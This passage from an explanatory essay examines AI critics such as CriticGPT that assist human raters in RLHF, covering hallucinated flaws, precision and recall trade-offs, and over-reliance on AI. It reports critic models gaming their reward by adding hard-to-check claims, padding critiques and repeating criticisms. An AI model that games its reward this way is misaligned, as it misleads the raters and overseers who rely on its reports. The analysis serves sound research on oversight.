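so $h_0$ is about 0.14. If they kept only 89% of the correct reports, the share they kept of GPT-4's points in general, $h_0$ is about 0.22. The calculation mixes an average with a median, and the problems that GPT-4 missed may have been harder than the rest. Even so, both values are far below the 0.5 that developers managed alone. Willingness to believe the critic was not the obstacle. When the researchers supplied a review that listed all the planted problems, the developers' final reports usually included every one.

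This looks worse than the result for summaries, where critiques raised detection of planted flaws by 18 points. One reason may be that the unassisted developers already found half of the problems, while the raters of summaries found about a quarter. The instructions also differed. Saunders and colleagues told their raters to list as many flaws as they could, whereas the developers were writing a normal code review and could stop when it looked complete. Tufano and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing the automated review only after the developer has submitted comments, which would preserve the independent search.

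### From finding flaws to choosing an answer

A long list of flaws helps training only if it leads the rater to a better verdict. That verdict is usually a choice between answers, and the reward model learns only from the difference between their scores. If a critic lowers every answer's score by the same amount, the training signal does not change. In the summary experiment, the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9, but this drop helps training only if the worse summaries lost more points than the better ones, which the average does not show.

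Saunders and colleagues had first asked raters to compare summaries with the help of critiques, and checked their choices against the combined judgement of five unassisted people. Human-written critiques made the choices significantly more accurate, but the gains from model-written critiques were small and within the noise. The researchers abandoned this design because it required so much labelling. They then asked raters to list flaws instead, partly because they expected an effect to be easiest to measure on that task.

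Judging assisted raters against five unassisted people may have understated how much the critic helped. If a critique reveals a flaw that most of the five missed, the assisted rater makes the right choice but the comparison counts it as an error. This problem didn't arise in McAleese and colleagues' smaller experiment, where automatic tests decided which contest program was correct. The critic gave no significant help there either, but that test was unusually hard. OpenAI's researchers have thus tested twice whether model-written critiques improve raters' choices, and neither test showed a clear improvement.

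The newest large study of assisted rating, by Shi and colleagues in October 2026, measured how often raters' verdicts were right, but it tested other kinds of help rather than critiques. It collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, in tasks such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents and detecting deceptive answers. Panels of three unassisted raters were right 62.5% of the time. When a model gave them three candidate answers with a short rationale for each, panels were right 61.7% of the time. When the model instead split the task into smaller questions and answered those it was confident about, they were right 64.5% of the time.

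These averages combine very different results across tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on one set of questions about bias and fairness, but the candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions. The assistant couldn't search the web for the factual questions, which probably made its suggestions worse. This observational study doesn't change the figures for critiques, but it is a reason not to expect one figure to hold across tasks.

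### The answers first rated "flawless"

In a test close to everyday rating work, McAleese and colleagues had a version of CriticGPT criticise a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that a first rater had called flawless.

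The 6% describes "flawless" answers in general, whereas the 24% describes only those in which the critic had already reported a problem, so comparing the two doesn't show that critiques make raters four times as likely to notice a missed flaw. At least three things could contribute to the gap.

Suppose that critiques don't influence reviewers, and that the critic is only good at picking out suspicious answers. Let $f$ be the share of answers in which it reports a problem. Reviewers would mark down 6% of all answers, and if the critic picked all of those, they would make up $6\%/f$ of the answers it picked. This is 24% if $f=25\%$, but only 10% if $f=60\%$, in which case something else must explain the rest. A fairly small $f$ is plausible, because the version of CriticGPT in this test reported relatively few problems. This kind of selection would still be useful, since it sends reviewers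 to the answers that most need a second look, but it would not mean that critiques help anyone see a flaw.

Some reviewers surely noticed problems they would otherwise have missed, as raters did with the planted flaws in summaries. It is hard to say how many, partly because CriticGPT itself was trained on code.

A critic may lead a reviewer to believe in a hallucinated flaw or treat a nitpick as serious. OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing the model's hallucinations. McAleese and colleagues report hundreds of errors found in the training data, but the reviewers who confirmed those errors had just read the critic's case for them. These reviewers were judging a complaint, which is a different task from rating an answer afresh.

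A better-controlled version would take the answers the critic had picked out and show reviewers half of them with the critique and half without, which would remove the effect of selection. Specialists could then audit a sample of the answers that reviewers marked down, to check whether the critiques had helped reviewers find real flaws or only persuaded them that flaws existed. The audit would be needed because natural answers, unlike the summaries with planted flaws, have no list of known flaws to check against.

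### From better labels to a better policy

Assisted ratings are meant to help train a better policy, but neither OpenAI experiment trained one on them. Saunders and colleagues mention doing so as a possible next step. McAleese and colleagues ruled out comparing policies trained with and without critiques because of the cost, and assumed instead that catching more bugs leads to better training data, and better data to a better policy. To find the best balance between missed bugs and false alarms, they would have needed to repeat the whole process for each setting of the critic. OpenAI nevertheless said in the announcement that it was beginning to integrate similar critics into its labelling work.

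The assumption could fail if critics introduce new biases, as McAleese and colleagues fear, because consistent errors harm training more than random ones. Suppose unassisted raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time on every kind of prompt, and their errors are random. Assisted raters choose it 95% of the time on 90% of prompts. On the other 10%, the critic makes the same false complaint about the better answer every time, and raters choose that answer only 30% of the time.

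The assisted raters are right 88.5% of the time overall, so the critic would look beneficial in any study of label quality. But training pushes the policy towards the majority's choice on each kind of prompt. With the penalty $\beta=0.1$ used earlier, training on the unassisted ratings multiplies the odds of the correct answer by $4^{10}$, about a million, on every prompt. Training on the assisted ratings multiplies the odds of the *wrong* answer by $(7/3)^{10}$, about 4,800, on the tenth of prompts with the false complaint. The example is unfair to critics in one respect, because it assumes that unassisted raters have no consistent biases. Real raters have some, and a critic that corrected them could improve the policy by more than the change in label accuracy would suggest.

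Experimental evidence suggests that AI help pushes labels towards the model's own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers on subjective labelling tasks, people who saw a model's suggested labels adopted them often enough to shift the overall mix. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster. When the researchers graded the model against these labels, its scores for some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect is probably smaller for raters who read critiques of code, because a critique is harder to copy than a suggested label and bugs leave less room for influence than subjective tasks do.

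Saunders and colleagues came closest to testing the last step, by simulating the pressure of training without training a model. Their model wrote several summaries for the same question and one critique of each. Humans judged how valid and severe each critique was, and the researchers kept the summary that fared best in these judgements. Adding candidates strengthens the selection for summaries that survive criticism. Human rankers preferred the best of four summaries to the best of two. The best of eight was possibly worse than the best of four, although the data were noisy. One would expect such a decline if the selection had begun to favour summaries whose flaws the critiques leave out. The rankers could have missed such flaws too, in which case the true decline would be larger.

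*RLTHF* (2025) also comes close, since it did train policies and compare them. An AI model labelled pairs of answers, people labelled a targeted 6–7% of them, and the researchers trained a reward model on the combined labels and used it to relabel the whole dataset. According to an AI judge, the resulting policy was better than one trained on a full set of human labels. Labels from the AI alone did worse. On a dataset of assistant conversations, the policy trained on them beat the starting model in only 49.2% of comparisons, against 55.7% for the policy trained on human labels. So combining human and AI judgement can improve the finished policy, at least as rated by an AI judge. But the people and the model labelled separately, so the study doesn't measure how a policy changes when its raters have read a critic's opinion first.

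## Flaws that critics invent

The acceptance model left out false alarms. When a critic invents a flaw in a sound answer and the rater believes it, training rewards sound answers less relative to flawed ones.

### Hallucinated flaws, nitpicks and poor explanations

Here is an improved version of the file function. It resolves links and compares whole path components:

```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
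    root = os.path.realpath("/safedir")
    full = os.path.realpath(path)
    if os.path.commonpath([root, full]) != root:
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

Suppose a critic quotes the line with `commonpath` and says that `commonpath` compares paths character by character, so `/safedir_private/keys.txt` passes the check. This is a hallucinated flaw, a problem that the critic reports but the answer does not have. `commonpath` compares whole components, so the check rejects that file. The claim sounds plausible because it is true of a function with a similar name, `os.path.commonprefix`. A comment that `full` is a vague variable name would be a nitpick, a true but trivial complaint.

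The critic might also write that "symbolic links can still bypass this check". A rater who puts a link to `/etc/passwd` inside the directory will see the function refuse it, and may delete the comment as a hallucination. But the comment poorly explains a real flaw, the earlier timing bug, in which another process adds the link after the check. In both cases the obvious test fails to confirm the complaint, so the rater has to work out whether any other sequence of events would. That takes much longer than running a failing input that the critic supplied.

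Real critiques often mix these types. McAleese and colleagues print CriticGPT's comments on two human-written programs that encrypt and decrypt a given string. CriticGPT criticized one program for not handling messages that aren't strings, although the task specified a string. It then correctly pointed out that the decryption function returns raw bytes. In the other program, it criticized the name used to import the encryption library and the lack of a check for message tampering. The researchers note that at least one of these last two comments is a hallucinated bug, but don't identify it. The missing check is a real weakness, so the comment about the import is more likely to be the hallucinated one. Even that comment is partly right, since an outdated and insecure library does use the same name.

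Contractors in that study agreed with each other much more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about its other qualities, such as nitpicking. They would have counted a hallucinated flaw as real if it convinced them, so the study's hallucination rates probably leave out the most persuasive hallucinations.

### Why longer critiques find more and invent more

Recall is the share of an answer's real flaws that a critique reports, and precision is the share of the critique's complaints that are true. To see how raising one can lower the other, suppose a critic has five possible complaints about a program and lists them from most to least likely to be true. The complaints have independent chances of 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%.

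| Complaints listed | Real flaws reported, on average | Precision | Chance of at least one invented flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 85% | 28% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 77% | 57% |
| 4 | 2.7 | 68% | 83% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 58% | 97% |

Each extra complaint raises recall by less than the one before and makes an invented flaw more likely. McAleese and colleagues saw this pattern as critiques got longer. They also saw it across models, as those that hallucinated bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones. Their contractors rated whether a critique contained at least one hallucinated flaw, not how many, which corresponds to the last column of the table. This measure is harsh on long critiques because one invented flaw among ten good comments counts the same as an entirely invented critique.

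A better critic can improve on both measures at once. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer that OpenAI uses on its own software and offers to customers. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole code repository and could run code. A critic with those tools could try opening `/safedir_private/keys.txt` and drop its complaint about `commonpath`.

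### Force Sampling Beam Search

Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT cautious. Its complaints were more often right, but there were fewer of them, and on natural bugs it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues wanted longer critiques without retraining the critic, so they added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search:

1. The procedure forces the critic to quote a passage of the answer, which commits it to commenting on that passage.
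2. The critic writes several alternative continuations, and the reward model that was used to train the critic scores them.
3. The procedure forces another quoted passage and repeats the sampling and scoring.
4. Out of 28 samples in total, it picks the critique with the highest value of

$$r+\lambda n,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of quoted passages ("highlights") and $\lambda$ is the bonus for each one.

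Suppose the search has found three critiques, with one, three and six highlights, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.7 and 0.8. The search adds a bonus of $\lambda$ per highlight and picks the critique with the highest total. With no bonus, it picks the one with one highlight. With $\lambda=0.2$, the totals are 2.2, 2.3 and 2.0, so it picks the one with three, and with $\lambda=0.5$ it picks the one with six. Developers can therefore choose between caution and coverage after training. The researchers tried four values of $\lambda$, and their standard setting produced four highlights on average.

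Forcing the critic to include a quotation makes it find fault with something, so the quality of the result depends on the reward model screening out bad comments. The reward model only predicts how contractors would rank critiques and has no other way to distinguish true complaints from false ones. Even so, the search produced longer, more comprehensive critiques and reduced the rate of hallucinations and nitpicks. Applying the same reward models to ordinary ChatGPT worked less well.

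Raters working alone wrote the fewest critiques with invented or trivial problems, followed by raters assisted by CriticGPT, then CriticGPT alone, then ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues describe the models' rates as much higher than the humans', and CriticGPT's rate as still quite high in absolute terms. On natural bugs, assisted raters achieved a better combination of coverage and accuracy than CriticGPT alone did at any setting of $\lambda$. But the researchers say they don't know which balance between the two would help raters most in RLHF.

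### The critic's incentive to convince

CriticGPT is itself a policy, and training rewards it for critiques that contractors accept, whether or not each claim is right. Inserting bugs into the code only partly limits this problem, because the inserted bugs don't help contractors check a critique's other claims.

A simple calculation shows when a doubtful claim pays. Suppose a claim is true with probability $p$, and a rater recognises a false claim with probability $d$. If a claim that the rater believes raises the critique's rating by one point and a claim that the rater sees through lowers it by one point, adding the claim raises the expected rating when

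$$1-(1-p)d>(1-p)d, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d<\frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

Training rewards the critic for including claims that have only a 20% chance of being true if raters catch fewer than 62.5% of the false ones. Raters will catch a false claim about a variable name almost every time, but they may miss one about an obscure library. Training therefore favours claims that are hard to check.

Training did reduce the problem. OpenAI reports that trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases on natural bugs, partly because CriticGPT made fewer nitpicks and hallucinated less often. The contractors were told to favour accurate critiques and evidently marked down many false claims. But the result would be the same if CriticGPT had learned to avoid only the kinds of false claim that contractors recognise. An audit by specialists could distinguish the two explanations.

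*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of a critic exploiting its reward. The team, at Alibaba, trained models to read two answers, critique them and choose the better one. Rewarding only the choice leaves the critique unchecked, because a model can choose correctly half the time by guessing, whatever it writes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques were flawed in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%. The study counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match one written by a person, so these figures may include some sound critiques that raised different points.

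The team therefore added a reward for agreeing with the human critique. They first used recall, the share of the human's points that the model's critique also made. The model learned to write too many criticisms, because an extra one could raise recall but never lower it. Its training reward rose while its benchmark performance fell.

The best version of the recall measure gave the right verdict on 46 of the 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand. But nobody had optimised those critiques against the measure, and it failed once a model was optimised to score well on it.

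The researchers then switched to F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. This removed the reward for indiscriminate complaints, but in long training runs the model learned another exploit, which was to repeat identical criticisms. Its responses grew very long and its reward for critiques rose, while its choices between answers got worse. The researchers then had the AI model that compared the critiques check for repetition first. Wang and colleagues report these failures without figures, so their size is unclear. The critic was exploiting an automatic comparison with human critiques, and human raters would probably notice the same comment appearing ten times. They are less likely to notice a handful of extra complaints that all sound reasonable.

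### How often code reviewers raise false alarms

OpenAI chose precision over recall for its deployed reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers stop using a noisy tool, so they accepted slightly lower recall in exchange for more reliable comments. They want comments that maximise

$$P\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{check}}-(1-P)\,C_{\text{false}},$$

where $P$ is the chance that the comment is correct, $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost it saves if it is, $C_{\text{check}}$ is the cost of checking it, and $C_{\text{false}}$ is the damage done by a false alarm. A comment is worth showing when this value is positive, which means that

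$$P>\frac{C_{\text{check}}+C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{saved}}+C_{\text{false}}}.$$

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the comment points out a bug, and catching it now saves an hour, the reviewer should report it whenever they are more than about 21% sure. If the comment is a nitpick about style that saves 4 minutes, the formula gives a threshold above 100%. The reviewer should then leave it out even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes longer than the time it saves.

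Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. This figure measures how useful developers find the comments and is at best a rough guide to precision. Authors may ignore a correct comment that they consider unimportant, and they may change code in response to a false one, particularly when an AI assistant does the work.

Two studies from 2026 measured false alarms more directly. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared AI reviews of proposed code changes with human reviewers' comments on the same changes. Eight models found only 15–31% of the issues that the human reviewers had raised. Their hallucination rates ranged from about 19% for GPT-4o to 42% for a Llama model, and precision again traded off against recall across models. An AI judge scored the reviews, and several of the models were already old.

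In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three much newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Each reviewed the same 90 patches at three levels of effort and could run its own tests. The patches were attempts by AI agents to fix issues in Django, a web framework, and all had passed a benchmark's standard tests. Stricter tests and a manual check of the labels showed that 35 were correct and 55 were wrong.

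The reviewers rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews, or 9%. Their instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a defect that matters. In most of these false alarms, they objected to behaviour that the project's official fix shares, which suggests that they often described the code accurately but demanded more than the maintainers did. AI models classified the objections, and no person validated the results. But the reviewers also accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews, or 59%. Some of those patches may have been fine, because 32 of the 55 failed a test for behaviour that the issue may not require. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses AI code review.

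A false-alarm rate of 9% sounds harmless, but its effect depends on how many of the patches are wrong. In this sample most were, and 205 of the 232 rejections (88%) were justified. Shen and colleagues calculate that across all Django patches that pass the standard tests, only 16.7% are wrong. With the same error rates, just 49% of rejections would then be justified:

$$\frac{0.167\times0.414}{0.167\times0.414+0.833\times0.086}\approx0.49.$$

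As a policy's answers improve during training, a larger share of an unchanged critic's complaints is false, because there are fewer real flaws to report and more sound answers to complain about.

Developers can try to filter out false complaints before anyone sees them. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes a method that checks whether a review comment fits the code it refers to, without a correct review for comparison. On software projects at Atlassian, it achieved an F1 score of 0.85, and about 67% of its assessments agreed with developers' preferences among the comments. A filter like this might remove the false claim about `commonpath`, but it could also remove the badly explained comment about symbolic links.

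### What false alarms do to training

In the earlier worked example, raters who relied on the critic accepted 86.5% of answers with timing bugs. Now suppose the critic invents a flaw in 30% of correct answers and raters believe it 40% of the time. They then accept

$$1-0.3\times0.4=88\%$$

of correct answers, only 1.5 points more. Without a critic, they accepted all the correct answers and 70% of those with timing bugs, a gap of 30 points. If raters believed more than 45% of the invented flaws, they would accept the buggy answers more often than the correct ones.

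This comparison assumes that the critic invents flaws only in correct answers. If it invents them equally often in flawed answers, raters accept 12% fewer answers of every kind, including those with timing bugs, whose acceptance falls to about 76%. The policy that comes out of training is very different in the two cases. The figures below use the same starting policy, reward and $\beta$ as before:

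| Ratings used for training | Correct | Prefix bugs | Timing bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 93.1% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Critic, no false alarms | 83.4% | 0.3% | 16.2% |
| Critic, false alarms on all answers equally | 80.9% | 0.6% | 18.5% |
| Critic, false alarms on correct answers only | 60.3% | 0.8% | 38.9% |

False alarms spread evenly over all answers do little damage, because they lower the reward for correct and flawed answers by similar amounts. Most of the harm comes from false alarms that fall more heavily on correct answers, which could happen when the correct solution is less familiar. For example, to avoid the timing bug, a function has to open each directory on the path in turn and reject any links, which takes several uncommon system calls. A critic has more to misunderstand in that code than in a simple path check. How often real critics behave this way would have to be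 measured, and the last row of the table shows an extreme case.

Trębacz and colleagues also distinguish deployed reviewers from the automatic checks that OpenAI uses to train models. They accept over-sensitive training checks because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more in training. That is reasonable if the extra false alarms are spread evenly. Automatic checks also have the advantage that no person has to review what they flag. A critic for human raters falls between the two because its output feeds into training, where high recall is valuable, but people with limited time have to check it first.

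There is some evidence that better critiques lead to better policies. Wang and colleagues trained the same starting policy with each of two reward models, one that had learned from human critiques and one that had learned only from correct choices. The first produced the better policy in 52.3% of comparisons and the second in 39.4%, with the rest tied. AI models judged these comparisons, and no human raters read the critiques, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer false complaints.

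We mostly have to infer what a policy would learn from a critic's false alarms. It would probably learn to avoid whatever draws complaints. If a critic regularly objects to missing error handling, as CriticGPT did with the encryption program, answers with unnecessary checks will get better ratings, and the policy will add such checks everywhere. This makes code longer but is otherwise fairly harmless. It would be worse if the policy gave up a correct but unusual method for a familiar one with a bug that the critic misses. In factual writing, the policy might replace specific, accurate statements with vague ones that the critic can't dispute. Trębacz and colleagues warn of a similar risk, that a model trained too hard against a checker may produce "overly cautious or stylised outputs", but they report no measurement of it.

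Developers could test for this effect by having specialists sort the critic's complaints about the starting policy into true and false ones, then counting how often each kind recurs after training. A policy that is getting better at the task should mainly lose the features that drew true complaints. If the features that drew false complaints disappear just as quickly, the policy is also learning to avoid things the critic wrongly calls flaws.

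## Raters who trust the critic too much or too little

A correct report from the critic can improve a rating and a hallucinated flaw can spoil it, but only if the rater believes what the critic reports. Urging raters to trust the critic more would make them accept more of both, and urging caution would do the opposite. Developers want raters who follow the critic when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. To measure this, researchers score raters separately on cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

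### Measuring reliance

Let $m$ be the share of cases in which the AI gives the right verdict. Call the accuracy of assisted raters $q_1$ on those cases and $q_0$ on the cases where the AI is wrong, as Shi and colleagues do. Overall accuracy is then

$$m\,q_1+(1-m)\,q_0.$$

Jain and colleagues say raters over-rely on the AI when their accuracy on cases it gets wrong, $q_0$, is significantly lower than that of unassisted raters on the same cases. They measure under-reliance by assisted raters' error rate when the AI is right, $1-q_1$. This rate isn't compared with that of unassisted raters, so a high value may only mean that the cases were hard. Comparing $q_1$ with unassisted accuracy on the same cases shows whether the AI helped.

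Suppose that unassisted raters are right 70% of the time, both where the AI is right and where it is wrong, and that the AI is right 80% of the time. With its help, their accuracy rises to 85% where the AI is right and falls to 40% where it is wrong. Overall accuracy goes up from 70% to 76%, so the assistant would look like a success in a study that reported only the total. But raters now correct fewer of the AI's errors, which are where a policy can most easily earn reward for wrong answers, so the assistant may well make training worse.

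In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, candidate answers similarly raised panels' accuracy by 7.3 points where the model was right but lowered it where the model was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed. On unsafe plans by AI agents, panels' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% when the model split up the task, while their accuracy on safe plans rose.

Some researchers use the term over-reliance more loosely. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The researchers call this over-reliance, but people did no worse than they would have alone, even where the model was wrong. The gain may have been smaller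 there because wrong suggestions contained little that could help.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to signs that it isn't. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. If the critic falsely claims that `commonpath` compares paths character by character, a rater with automation bias lowers the rating without testing the claim. A rater with confirmation bias looks it up and counts several warnings about character-by-character comparison as support, although they concern `commonprefix`.

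People can also trust a machine too little. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research finding that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms humans overall. A rater who catches the critic inventing a flaw in one program may therefore dismiss its correct report on the next.

Deferring to the AI can be a reasonable choice for the rater. If the AI is right more often than the rater, and checking takes ten minutes, copying its verdict is the easiest way to do well. Jain and colleagues note that over-reliance often reflects this kind of trade-off. But the developer gains nothing from it, because the AI's verdict was available without the rater.

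### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. Specially trained raters had labelled each one accurate or inaccurate. The team's AI fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects verbatim quotes, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Ordinary paid raters working alone were right on 75.1%, and their majority votes were right on 80.6%.

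People struggle to add anything when the AI is so much more accurate than they are. *Confirmation bias* cites a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in which teams of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams did better than either alone when the humans were the stronger partner. Jain and colleagues therefore looked for sentences on which people were stronger. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, against about 71% for the majority votes of unassisted raters. Using the human majority on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

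They then tested what to show the people who rate the difficult sentences. Ten separate groups averaged about 72 people each. One group worked alone and each of the others saw a different selection from the fact-checker's output. Five of the groups show the range of results:

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
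| Search results only | no significant change | no significant change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposed arguments | no significant change | no significant change | 64.9% |

The 45% is an estimate based on the group's overall accuracy and the share of verdicts that were right. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Raters who also saw the AI's confidence were right 84% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Raters followed the verdicts even though every confidence score in this set was 62% or lower.

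Evidence alone helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The quotes may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that sorting cases by the final verdict hides this, because a wrong verdict can follow from mostly correct evidence.

They call evidence the only form of help that achieved this combination, which overstates the contrast. A bare verdict and reasoning without a verdict also helped where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, neither caused a statistically significant loss, though at least one loss came close to significance. Evidence still has the strongest support, since it was the only form that significantly raised overall accuracy.

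Showing raters two opposed arguments neither helped nor hurt. The researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, and the display had twice as much text as the next longest display, so many raters may have ignored it. A preliminary experiment in *Confirmation bias* also found little effect. People who discussed hard questions with GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also read arguments for both answers and 75% for the model alone.

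Which display is best depends on how often the AI is right. With the rates in the table, reasoning and verdicts beat evidence alone when

$$m\,(86-79.3)>(1-m)(64-45),\qquad\text{or}\qquad m>0.74.$$

The AI was right on about 60% of the difficult sentences, so showing raters evidence worked better than showing them the AI's verdicts. If the same rates held for all 1,918 sentences, where the AI was right 87.7% of the time, showing verdicts would work better. A developer who tested displays on ordinary answers could easily choose one that does harm on difficult answers.

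Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from 264 people to combine the evidence display with the AI's verdicts. The majority votes of raters who saw the evidence were right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set, compared with 89.3% when the raters were unassisted and 87.7% for the AI alone.

The researchers acknowledge that some of the two-point gain over unassisted raters may come from practice. They opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, whereas the unassisted ratings came from the first round. They also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used for scoring, which biases both combined figures upward.

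In this scheme, the AI alone decides the other 1,638 sentences. Judging from its overall accuracy, it gets about 125 of them wrong, more than the roughly 111 it gets wrong among the difficult ones. Raters never see those 125 errors, so a better display would not help catch them.

### Practice, pay and warnings

Later experiments used the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unassisted, they were right on 74.1% of the difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the full output, with verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Combining their majority votes on these sentences with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an accuracy of 90.3% without assistance, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full output.

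The AI had not changed, so practised raters were taking advice from an assistant nearly 14 points less accurate than they were. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep adapting the assistance to its users. This matters for code critics because the contractors who worked with CriticGPT were experienced programmers. An assistant that helps beginners may hold experienced programmers back unless it is also better than they are.

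Over-reliance could also come from laziness, in which case paying for accuracy should reduce it. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Among unassisted raters, those offered the bonus scored 67.1% on the sentences that the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% for those not offered it, so the money had some effect. But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on these sentences than those without assistance.

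Warnings did not prevent over-reliance either, even though raters were told in the tutorial that the assistant made mistakes and every display had a caution above it. Raters were not using the assistant to save time, since every form of help made them slower.

Shi and colleagues tried to remove cues that might steer raters by showing three candidate answers in random order and withholding the model's confidence. When the model's favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the correct one only 11% of the time in a set on deception and 16% in a set on values, which is worse than chance. Either the text of the wrong answer was persuasive even when it wasn't labelled as the AI's preference, or people and the model favoured the same wrong answers. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people fixed on the first of two suggestions and discounted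 the second even when it was correct.

Dividing the task between the rater and the AI also causes problems. Xu and colleagues had a model split each question into smaller ones and give people the ones it was unsure about. In conversations where an AI might be acting deceptively, the smaller questions were about the topic, such as gardening advice, and none were about deception. People's accuracy on those cases did not improve. In one set of factual questions used by Shi and colleagues, the model had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

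### When research strengthens belief in a wrong answer

Raters might do better with more time to check what the AI tells them. For *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and his co-authors recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation involving Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the procedure was the same every time:

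1. Participants say how likely they think each answer is.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its argument, knowing that it is right most of the time but not always. Half of them also receive six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check it.
3. They revise their probabilities.
4. They spend about 20 minutes researching online, without other AI tools, and give their final probabilities.

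GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with research guidance were right on 73% and those without it on 74%, a difference easily explained by chance. Neither group did better than they would have by copying GPT-4's answer every time.

In both groups, confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research, even where the answer was wrong. Participants who found nothing against the answer often took that as evidence for it. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

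This reasoning isn't always mistaken. Suppose a participant starts out 75% sure that GPT-4 is right, and that 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer with probability $d$ and never cast doubt on a right one. Finding nothing should then raise the participant's confidence to

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75+0.25(1-d)}.$$

If research rarely exposes errors, say $d=0.2$, finding none should raise confidence only to 79%. A rater who thinks research usually exposes them, with $d=0.8$, will go to 94%. On an unfamiliar legal question, a rater can easily overestimate how much a short search would turn up.

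The average result is stronger evidence of bias than any single case. Evidence tends to favour the truth, so people who weigh it correctly should on average lose confidence in wrong answers as they research, at least when confidence is measured in log-odds, as it was here. These participants gained confidence. But GPT-4 answered only 12 of the questions wrongly, and the easy-to-find sources on those may mislead careful people too. The participants' research was still of some use, since they moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones.

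The guidance, which came closest to what a critic does, made participants more hesitant without making them better at spotting errors. Those who received it moved towards wrong answers just as much as the others did, but less towards right ones. This was partly because the guidance was often poor. For the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Following the suggestions also took time and effort that participants could have spent on their own ideas.

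More time might not help if people use it to collect support for what they already believe. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* recommends testing whether extra time makes judges better or worse when their initial belief is wrong.

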